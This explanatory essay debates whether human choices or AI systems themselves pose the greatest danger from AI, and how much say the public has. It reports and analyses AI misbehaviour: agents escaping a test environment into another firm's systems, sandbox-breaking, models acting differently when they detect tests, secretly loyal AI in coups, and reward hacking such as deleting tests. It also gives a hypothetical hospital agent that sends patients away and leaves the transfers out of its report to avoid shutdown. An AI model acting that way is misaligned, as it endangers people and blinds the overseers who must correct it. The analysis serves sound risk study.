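# Are human choices the greatest danger from AI, and how much say does the public have in them?

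## What the two questions mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or recognising a face. The best-known systems today are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce new text or computer code. OpenAI, an American company, brought them to a mass audience with the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Many models now also work as *AI agents*, taking a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *Frontier AI* usually refers to the most capable models at any given time and to the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a firm that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

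The first question is about the main source of danger from AI. Almost everyone accepts that AI can do harm, but people disagree about where the harm comes from. Some think the main danger lies in the people who build, direct and deploy AI. Others think that AI systems can become dangerous in their own right, or that competition drives companies and countries towards outcomes none of them wants. The second question is about how much power the public has over human choices about AI. Here, "the public" means everyone who neither runs an AI company nor holds high office, and "a say" means the ability to change what companies and governments do, whether by voting, suing, protesting or taking part in a consultation.

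### The kinds of risk

*Misuse* means a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026) gives a case from the war in Yemen, where Houthi rebels used AI to mimic an enemy commander's voice and order his troops to retreat.

*Negligence* is harm that people cause by building, testing or deploying AI without reasonable care. For example, a hospital might miss tumours because it installed a diagnostic program and never checked how well it worked on its own patients, even though nobody there intended any harm.

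*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Researchers call the effort to prevent this *alignment*.

*Loss of control* goes further than misalignment and means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. The programmer with the deleted tests has a misaligned agent but has not lost control of it, since restoring the tests and closing the program takes a minute. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes the route to loss of control that worries people most. In this cycle, called recursive self-improvement, AI becomes good at training AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. At some point the systems can take charge of vital infrastructure and evade the protections humans have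 devised. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT who takes the danger seriously, told the broadcaster that there is "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the cycle is feasible.

*Structural risk* is danger that arises from competition or institutions, without any one actor intending it. Suppose two companies each want six more months to test a model. Each expects the other to release first, so both release now.

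*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sebastian Benthall (2026) found the bracketed phrase in his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, grimly funny and asked what could be as bad as extinction. A common answer is that people could survive under a dictatorship that AI surveillance has made impossible to overthrow.

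Existential risk describes how severe a harm could be, while misuse, negligence, misalignment and structural risk describe its cause. Each might produce anything from a trivial nuisance to an existential catastrophe. One cause can also lead to another. A race between companies can shorten testing, poor testing can let a misaligned system through, and a capable enough misaligned system might escape human control. Both humans and AI contribute to the damage at nearly every step of such a chain.

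### The warnings of September 2026

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) finds that arguments about AI and extinction have flared up at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. Sinha names two triggers for the September 2026 episode, a resignation and the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into another AI firm's systems.

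On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

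Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that improve themselves.

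The figure is one informed person's judgement, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Michael Vermeer, a specialist in the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, says such numbers pass for forecasts but are better understood as "prophecies", because each rests on assumptions that nobody can test. But Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Senator Bernie Sanders quickly promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had also published warnings, and Amodei's included proposals for slowing down.

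Some critics questioned the motive behind the warning. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that talk of rogue agents and civilisational disaster generates press and impresses investors. Coxon does not fit this argument well. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, though he still holds a stake in OpenAI. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained more broadly that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years and that journalists assume the people making the technology must know best. These criticisms are a good reason to look for evidence outside the companies, but they do not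 show that the warning is false, since a firm can profit from a real danger.

### What people mean when they say that humans are the threat

The replies began within two days and were still appearing at the end of November. In a large share of them, the writers told readers to fear the people rather than the machines, though they did not all mean the same people.

The journalist Carl Franzen argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that the people to fear are those who intend harm. He expects humans to train AI for destructive missions and send it against other humans, which he thinks is far more likely than an AI setting out to exterminate everyone. He reasons that any system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other, friendly AI systems to fight back with. The first reason assumes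 that good values come with intelligence, which people who worry about misalignment deny.

In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Michael Hiltzik (2026) worries about human carelessness and says almost nothing about malice. He argues that the systems that supposedly ran wild in 2026 were still under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Sinha adds that words such as "rogue" and "breakout" make an engineering fault sound like a drama about a mind. In *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that anybody unhappy with today's AI can turn it off, because it needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans around the clock. Gyges's remedy is to make companies watch their systems as airlines,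 pharmacists and banks must watch theirs.

A human threat can also come from institutions whose rivalry produces harm that nobody chose. Coxon's own account is the best evidence of this. As Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pressing on. Rhodes describes the same pattern on a larger scale. The companies say only government can slow them down, the government says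 the market will set the pace, and both say the race with China rules out stopping anyway.

Some critics who blame human choices mean almost only the choices of AI companies. Marx thinks the greater threat is the damage that AI firms do to the environment. The former Spanish minister Alberto Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, says that the story of Frankenstein's monster distracts people from the doctor. He lists lost jobs, the climate damage from data centres, and the power that a few private firms have gained over other countries' computing and security systems. Such harm can follow from a company succeeding at what it set out to do, so it belongs with structural risk more than with misuse or negligence.

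Coxon and his critics therefore agree more than the headlines suggest. Both Coxon and Hiltzik accuse the companies of acting irresponsibly. They disagree about whether irresponsible people could build something that nobody can then switch off. Coxon believes they could, and soon, while Hiltzik thinks humans can control these systems if they bother to.

### What "greatest" can mean

A danger can be the greatest because it is the most likely, because it is the most severe, or because it does the most harm today. Benthall's post separates likelihood from severity with a formula that risk analysts use:

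R = H × E × V

R is the risk, H the probability of the hazard, E the exposure (the value of what could be lost) and V the vulnerability (how badly the hazard would damage it). E is at its maximum for extinction. Benthall notes that it then includes every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out, but he adds that more mundane losses are far more likely.

Extinction would kill all of the about eight billion people alive, so V is 1, and at Hubinger's 10% the expected loss is 800 million lives. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand gets an expected loss of 80,000 lives, and can reasonably rank several other dangers higher. But if that person also counts everyone who might live in later centuries, the expected loss becomes enormous again. Two people may therefore rank extinction differently because they disagree about AI, or because they disagree about how much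 future generations count, and no experiment on AI will settle the second disagreement.

Other writers rank dangers by the harm they do now. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic argues that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc AI causes. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that AI already causes harm and thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

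Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which danger is greatest, because they mean different things by "greatest". Suppose both accept that criminals will use AI to defraud a great many people this year, and that AI has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity by 2050. One calls fraud the greatest danger because it is happening, while the other chooses extinction because nothing could be worse.

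The quarrel of September 2026 was partly about wording. Hubinger's view that today's models pose little risk of extinction is compatible with everything Marcetic and Marcus say about present harm. Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 in his title, whereas Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. But a real disagreement remains once the words are clear, because Marcus calls the extinction scenarios absurd and Hubinger gives them more than a one in ten chance. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that he had not yet seen a compelling account of how extinction could physically happen. He also said that shortages of chips and data centres may hold the models back, a claim that can be checked against evidence.

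### Why the two questions belong together

If human choices are a large part of the danger, it matters who makes them and who can change them. Coxon drew this conclusion in September when he said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI this powerful. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why anyone is giving these companies such power over the human future, whether or not extinction is likely. Who decides also matters for those who fear the systems more than the people, because a misaligned model, so far, does not build or release itself. Until people lose control of it, somebody can still decide to test it longer or turn it off.

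The kind of influence the public would need depends on which human threat is meant. To guard against people who intend harm, the public would need influence over who gets access to powerful models and how police and armies use them. To guard against carelessness, it would need safety standards and courts that make negligent firms pay damages. Rivalry is harder to address because a rule that binds one company but not its competitors may only help them get ahead, and voters in one country cannot vote in another.

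## The case that people are the danger

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that an AI would probably never want to destroy humanity, but that some person would do it if the means were cheap enough. He defends this view in *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords*, a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, and in a blog post, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

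Huemer illustrates how existing chatbots work by imagining someone in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers. A sheet with more numbers comes in through a slot, and the person multiplies and adds for about a million years before passing a sheet back. The first sheet encodes a question to a chatbot, and the second encodes its answer. The person understands neither the question nor the answer, and Huemer sees no reason to think a computer understands them just because it does the same arithmetic faster. He also sees no reason to think the computer has desires.

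A machine without desires can still kill. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person, and the backup driver was not watching. Huemer points out that the car only failed to brake and did not swerve after her. He argues that killing every human would take a long, intricate plan that countered everything people did to save themselves, and he finds it very hard to see how a program could produce one by mistake.

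If someone did build an AI with real desires, Huemer expects its makers to give it kind ones. He also denies that intelligence alone would give it a motive for mass killing, since people are far more intelligent than ants and have never tried to exterminate them. Even a hostile AI might fail. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, reportedly had an IQ of 167, but it did not get him out of prison because his guards already had physical control over him. Huemer thinks people will keep a similar advantage over any AI they build.

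Huemer notes that we have "definite, empirical proof" that a few people would kill on any scale open to them, while nobody has such proof of killer computers. He considers it lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make. If a cheap and common technology could end the species, he argues, somebody would use it, and he names the terrorist group ISIS as one that would not hesitate to commit genocide. So even if a superintelligence had excellent safety features, we would still have to stop people from switching them off. Huemer also grants that a computer error in an AI-run weapons system might start a war, which would be a case of negligence.

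Huemer's claims about humans are much firmer than his claims about machines. He ties having goals to having feelings, but a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. A chess program works towards a win and revises its plan whenever the opponent replies, though nobody supposes that it cares. OpenAI's agents took a series of steps to break into Hugging Face, and whether they understood any of them made no difference to the victim. Huemer also concedes that an AI modelled on ordinary humans might treat us as humans have treated weaker tribes and other species, so he advises developers to model AI on the best people they know. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and the best people wrote very little of it. The prison works only while somebody keeps the AI inside, and for an agent with access to the internet and a company's code, that depends on how careful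 the company is.

One can argue that people are the main danger without assuming anything about machine minds. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever has it, and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies. On this view, it matters less whether the system itself gets out of control. Nielsen adds that many people find a rogue AI implausible and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. Huemer avoids that mistake, but the slogan that we should fear the people and not the machines makes it more likely. A technology that gave a million people each the means to end the world would be very dangerous even if it had no will of its own.

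### The rogue human comes first

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that any harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help.

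The reasoning behind this seems to be that a person with an AI can do at least as much as the AI alone, however good the models become. The person can supply whatever the AI lacks, such as a pair of hands or a laboratory pass. If an attack takes ten steps and AI can manage only seven, the AI would fail alone, but a person willing and able to do the other three could already use it to complete the attack.

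This argument about timing is strong, but it depends on somebody wanting to cause the harm. Plenty of people want to commit fraud, spy on opponents or hold on to power, so rogue humans will almost certainly cause those harms before rogue AI does. Very few people want everyone dead. Huemer would answer that a few are enough, and he is right if the weapon is sufficiently cheap. If building it still takes a large organisation, the shortage of willing people offers some protection. The argument also leaves open whether the later danger might be larger.

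Lazar and colleagues also worried about the signatories themselves. In their reading of history, the greatest risks come from people who use their control of a technology to gather wealth and power, and the executives who signed were in the best position to do that. They suspected that rules against future rogue systems would entrench the leading companies. They also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to national governments. Since no executive did this, Lazar and colleagues concluded that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off. They also concluded that more urgent harms, such as inequality and the loss of freedom, should come first.

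That inference was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. Hubinger believes in the danger and still works at Anthropic. If Coxon is right about competitive pressure, the fact that the data centres are still running is weaker evidence about belief than it seemed. The claim that present harms deserve attention still stands. Marcus repeated it in September 2026, while granting that Coxon's posts help show what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think.

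### A person behind every machine

Hiltzik goes further, writing that "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own," and he applies this to the industry's successes as well as its accidents. OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician who had been working on the problem with colleagues, using an OpenAI system as a tool, in effect accused the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied this but could not rule out that anonymised data from the group's use of its products had helped improve its models. When Anthropic credited its model Claude with discovering a new enzyme, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre replied that his team had already found the pattern and had revealed it to Claude while using it. Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier published work and had not trained Claude on users' conversations.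 Hiltzik also blames OpenAI for the break-in at Hugging Face, saying the company deliberately disabled the guardrails that would have prevented it.

Two disputed cases are too few to support so general a claim, and a mathematician who learns from colleagues may still prove something new. Even if everything an AI does could be traced to a human decision, that would not mean humans could stop it, just as someone whose campfire sets a dry forest alight may be unable to put the fire out.

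*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, includes eight speakers who reasoned as Hiltzik does. They argued that AI systems are tools without a will, so the harm comes from human decisions that the tools amplify, and any danger to civilisation starts with human misuse. Many of their opponents are also concerned about human actors, but the two sides disagree about whether misuse is the danger instead of autonomous systems or in addition to them. Hiltzik's evidence supports the view that human conduct matters, but it gives little reason to think that this is the only danger.

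### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Vermeer, the RAND specialist whom Hiltzik quotes, gives a better reason for doubting that AI could wipe out humanity. In May 2025 he and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains their method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

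The RAND team examined nuclear war first and found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the ways they considered that AI might start one: a government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might break into the weapons systems itself. Even if the AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put up less ash than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs, even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

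Pathogens worried them more. A disease that killed 99.99% of those alive would still leave one person in 10,000:

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that an attacker could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. Communities that cut themselves off once they heard the news would be harder to kill, because the attacker would have to find them separately. The team could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but would not rule it out.

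The third scenario was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Factories can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some of these last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. With carbon dioxide, people could still retreat towards the poles. The authors called geoengineering a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they could not see exactly what AI would contribute.

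In every scenario an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade humans to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

Vermeer concludes that the attempt would fail without all four, but that someone might create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Overall, Vermeer judges that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

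This helps the case against people less than Hiltzik suggests. RAND concluded that extinction requires an actor who intends it, and that the actor can be a person or a machine. If an AI tricked chemical workers into making the gas, the disaster would require human action, but the workers would not intend it. Still, two of the four requirements are much easier for humans to meet. A group of people who wanted extinction would already have the objective, and they could maintain their own machines until near the end. The RAND team thought it plausible that various human actors could one day attack with a novel pathogen. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which all apply whoever the attacker is. He opposes halting AI, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

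A non-profit existential-risk group responded to the study a month later. Its members saw no reason why an AI much cleverer than the RAND team would use only the three methods the team had thought of. Their more interesting objection was that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI, or a group of people using one, that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The objection is valid in that RAND set out to study extinction and not conquest. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already entered their country, and the comparison assumes that an AI would have acquired something equivalent.

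AI now has some of the abilities that RAND treated as future ones. Vermeer described developers as trying to build more autonomous AI and said they had observed systems with a capacity for scheming and deception. By 2026, agents were ordinary products. The missing guardrails affect who is to blame for the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's agents plainly had the skill to carry it out. AI can therefore already work its way through other people's computer systems, though a firm that hosts AI models is a much easier target than a missile base or a chemical plant. The assumption about maintenance has held up better. Data centres still need people to supply their power and replace their parts, and an AI that killed those people without capable robots to take over would soon shut down.

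### Taking power without soldiers

People are more likely to use AI to seize power than to cause extinction, because someone who wants to rule needs a living population. In *Why They Disagree*, seven speakers feared that concentrated control of AI would lead to permanent authoritarian rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed version of this fear in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where they argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

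They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and both the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order. A third official obeyed, but the public had seen two refusals. Soldiers have also often refused to take part in coups. An AI workforce could remove this check, because its makers could build it to be loyal to one person.

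A coup could happen without anyone planning it from the start. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the generals are in a hurry. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots follow an illegal order.

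Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might instruct the AI systems that do its research to build the next generation so that it serves him while appearing to serve everyone. That generation would then do the same to its successor, until armies and ministries used systems that were secretly loyal to him. The three authors say this would have been very difficult in 2025, when the deception that developers could train into a model was basic and easy to find. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI research, because fewer humans would be there to notice.

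The remaining danger is that a few people might have powerful AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will command about 10²³ calculations per second, while estimates for one human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI made as good use of each calculation as a brain does, the company could run somewhere between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

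copies of a human-level worker, every one of them on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year. The average American works about 1,800. Whoever controlled such a workforce could set it to designing weapons or hacking into the military robots that a state already had. Gaining control of only part of the armed forces might be enough, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they kept the rest from intervening.

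The new rulers would also be unusually hard to remove. They could break a strike by replacing the strikers with AI, and later replace the people who had helped them. If they used AI to preserve their rule indefinitely, the coup would become an existential catastrophe.

Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would attempt this, or give a probability. Their argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and cyber attack, and much of it also depends on armies and governments handing their work to machines. They think the danger is significantly higher if one project is far ahead of the others, but still serious if several are level. The argument is hard to dismiss because it assumes so little about motive. Many people in history have tried to seize power, and for most of them success depended on whether others went along.

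### Why an obedient AI is no protection

If alignment work succeeds completely, a would-be dictator's robots will do exactly what the dictator intends. A model that failed to follow half its instructions would be dangerous to own, but it would also be a poor weapon. Training it to follow instructions reliably makes it a better weapon for whoever controls it.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AGI that developers fail to align may take power from humanity, but people may use an aligned one to cause a catastrophe. The paper concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse easier. Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

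One safeguard is to make AI loyal to the law instead of to a leader. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train systems to refuse help with a coup or with planting secret loyalties, but they acknowledge that this is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. An AI also usually knows less about its situation than a human officer would, so a plotter could mislead it about events. And if an AI may refuse its commander, people cannot always direct it, so if its judgement is bad, they have given up some control without any benefit.

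For this reason, many of their proposals concern people and institutions. They say no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and governments should buy military AI from several suppliers. Independent auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, and security should be strict enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with the models. The three authors admit that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these safeguards while taking power, so they want the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help a plot.

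Plotters might also rely on an AI that its developers had failed to align without realising it. Davidson and colleagues think the coup could well succeed for a time, until the AI took power from the plotters.

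## The case that AI systems can become the danger themselves

A plotter who loses power to his own AI has misjudged what it would do. Many researchers think that people with good intentions could make the same mistake and, if the system were capable enough, would have no chance to correct it. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in about five years unless people change course. He thinks humanity could then lose all power and die out, perhaps quickly. He points to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for how this could happen quickly. In that book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that nobody who builds a superintelligence with today's methods could control it, whatever they intended.

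Three philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, survey the reasoning behind such fears. They present it as an argument that aims to be plausible, not as a proof. In outline it runs:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line.
2. Training can give a system a goal that its developers did not intend.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped.
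4. A system that is capable enough could succeed.

If all this is true, people could lose control of an AI that nobody meant to be dangerous.

### How training can go wrong

In ordinary programming, a person writes every instruction, and anyone who wants to know why the program did something can read the code. In reinforcement learning, a central technique in modern AI, the developer instead sets a task and a rule for scoring the result. The system attempts the task, and the training process adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After enough rounds, the system may be very good at the task, but nobody has written down how it does it or exactly what it is aiming at.

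Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that researchers trained to win a boat-racing video game. The researchers rewarded it for points, which seemed reasonable, but it steered the boat in circles, collecting points repeatedly instead of winning the race.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good scoring rule. Researchers trained another system to gather virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it, but kept picking them up in places without monsters, where doing so wasted effort. Its behaviour in training could not have revealed the problem, because a system that collects shields for protection acts the same as one that collects them for their own sake when monsters are around.

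### Harm without malice

Neither game hurt anyone, but the same fault could. Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of admissions to its emergency department and tells it to make the average waiting time as short as possible. On a typical day 90 patients wait one hour each, and ten with complicated conditions wait eleven hours:

(90 × 1 + 10 × 11) ÷ 100 = 2 hours

The agent calculates that calling in another doctor would cut the average to an hour and a half. Sending the ten complicated patients to a hospital two hours away would cut it to one hour, because only the quick cases would be left in the calculation. So the agent sends them away. Some of them may die on the road, yet the agent has pursued exactly the score it was given. It bears the patients no ill will and doesn't need to be conscious to choose this option, only to calculate that it gives the lower average.

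Now suppose a nurse is about to find out, and the manager would then switch the agent off, which would send the average back to two hours. If the agent can predict this, and can stay on by leaving the transfers out of its daily report, then leaving them out gives it a better score. It has this incentive even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because staying on helps keep waiting times short, as it would help with almost any other task.

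A sensible hospital would forbid the agent from turning patients away, but it can only forbid tricks that someone has thought of. A more capable agent can find more tricks.

Bales and colleagues stress that the argument requires only that AI systems be very good at tasks useful for gaining power, not that they be conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Even if Huemer is right that a computer understands nothing, the ten patients would be no safer.

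### Why a system might seek power, and whether it could get it

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that a few subgoals, such as getting resources and staying in operation, help with many final goals. An AI whose only goal was to prove mathematical theorems could still use money to hire assistants or pay for more computing.

There are exceptions. Resources are little help to a system whose goal is to do nothing, and the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the more serious objection that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions and training methods will narrow down. A subgoal that is useful for most imaginable goals could be useless for the ones developers train for. Bales and colleagues agree that the argument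 would be better if its supporters paid more attention to likely goals. Still, shorter waiting times are an ordinary thing to ask for, and staying on helped achieve them.

Another researcher, Eric Drexler, has argued that people could build advanced AI that has no goals of its own. That may be possible, but companies have since moved toward AI that pursues goals, because customers will pay for agents that can complete long tasks.

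Franzen's hope that a very intelligent system would value humanity conflicts with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that this may be true of skill at achieving goals, but that a generally intelligent system would also reflect on its goals and give up bad ones. Bales and colleagues answer that history has examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection. If humans can combine intelligence with terrible goals, it is hard to see why AI could not.

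Even a system with a reason to seek power might not get it. Bales and colleagues describe three ways it could. It might be far more capable than people at things like persuasion, weapons design or trading shares. It might be one of many copies that work together, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand over power because the system is useful, as an army might let AI control its drones.

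The first way becomes more likely if recursive self-improvement works. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that it could carry AI far beyond human level, on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation can design a successor that is 10% better. After ten generations the improvement is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times

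and it keeps growing. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the system never gets more than about 21% better, however many generations follow. Bales and colleagues think neither side has made a fully convincing case. They also point out that intelligence may not be the kind of quantity that people can multiply. We might be able to say that one system is more intelligent than another without it making any sense to say "10% more".

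There is now some evidence on this, though not enough to settle it. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. It judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports METR's estimate that AI is making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. AI is therefore already speeding up work on its successors, while people still do the parts it cannot.

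### "But people built it"

Bales and colleagues doubt that it will be easy in practice for humans to control what AI systems are like, though they call the idea reasonable in principle. The argument for it is that humans create these systems, companies can design safe ones, governments can ban dangerous ones, and a catastrophe would be bad for business.

People who fear loss of control agree that every AI system exists because somebody chose to build it, but they say that good choices about how to use it will not always be enough. Even a careful developer has to find out what goal the training has produced. A system with the wrong goal might behave well throughout development so that it gets released, then behave differently. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. If it happened, passing a safety test would show very little. Some developers might also ignore the danger, or rush because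 of competitors.

Bales and colleagues compare the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He made the wish freely and meant no harm, but his food turned to gold too. Developers of a weak system can fix this kind of mistake, because they can see the boat going in circles, stop the program and change the scoring rule. They lose that chance once a system can hide the fault or prevent anyone from switching it off, however good the owner's intentions are.

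This is why Krueger proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He thinks other measures might reduce the risk of extinction, but not to an acceptable level. In his view, human choices matter enormously, but the most important ones are made before the system exists.

### What tests found in 2026

Anthropic tests its models for unwanted behaviour before it releases them. In one set of tests, it placed models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports rates of 3.3% and 3.1% for two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. This drop counts against the idea that misbehaviour must get worse as models improve.

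However, the newer models also seem better at detecting tests. Anthropic had investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and counted how often the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. This happened in 32% of test transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

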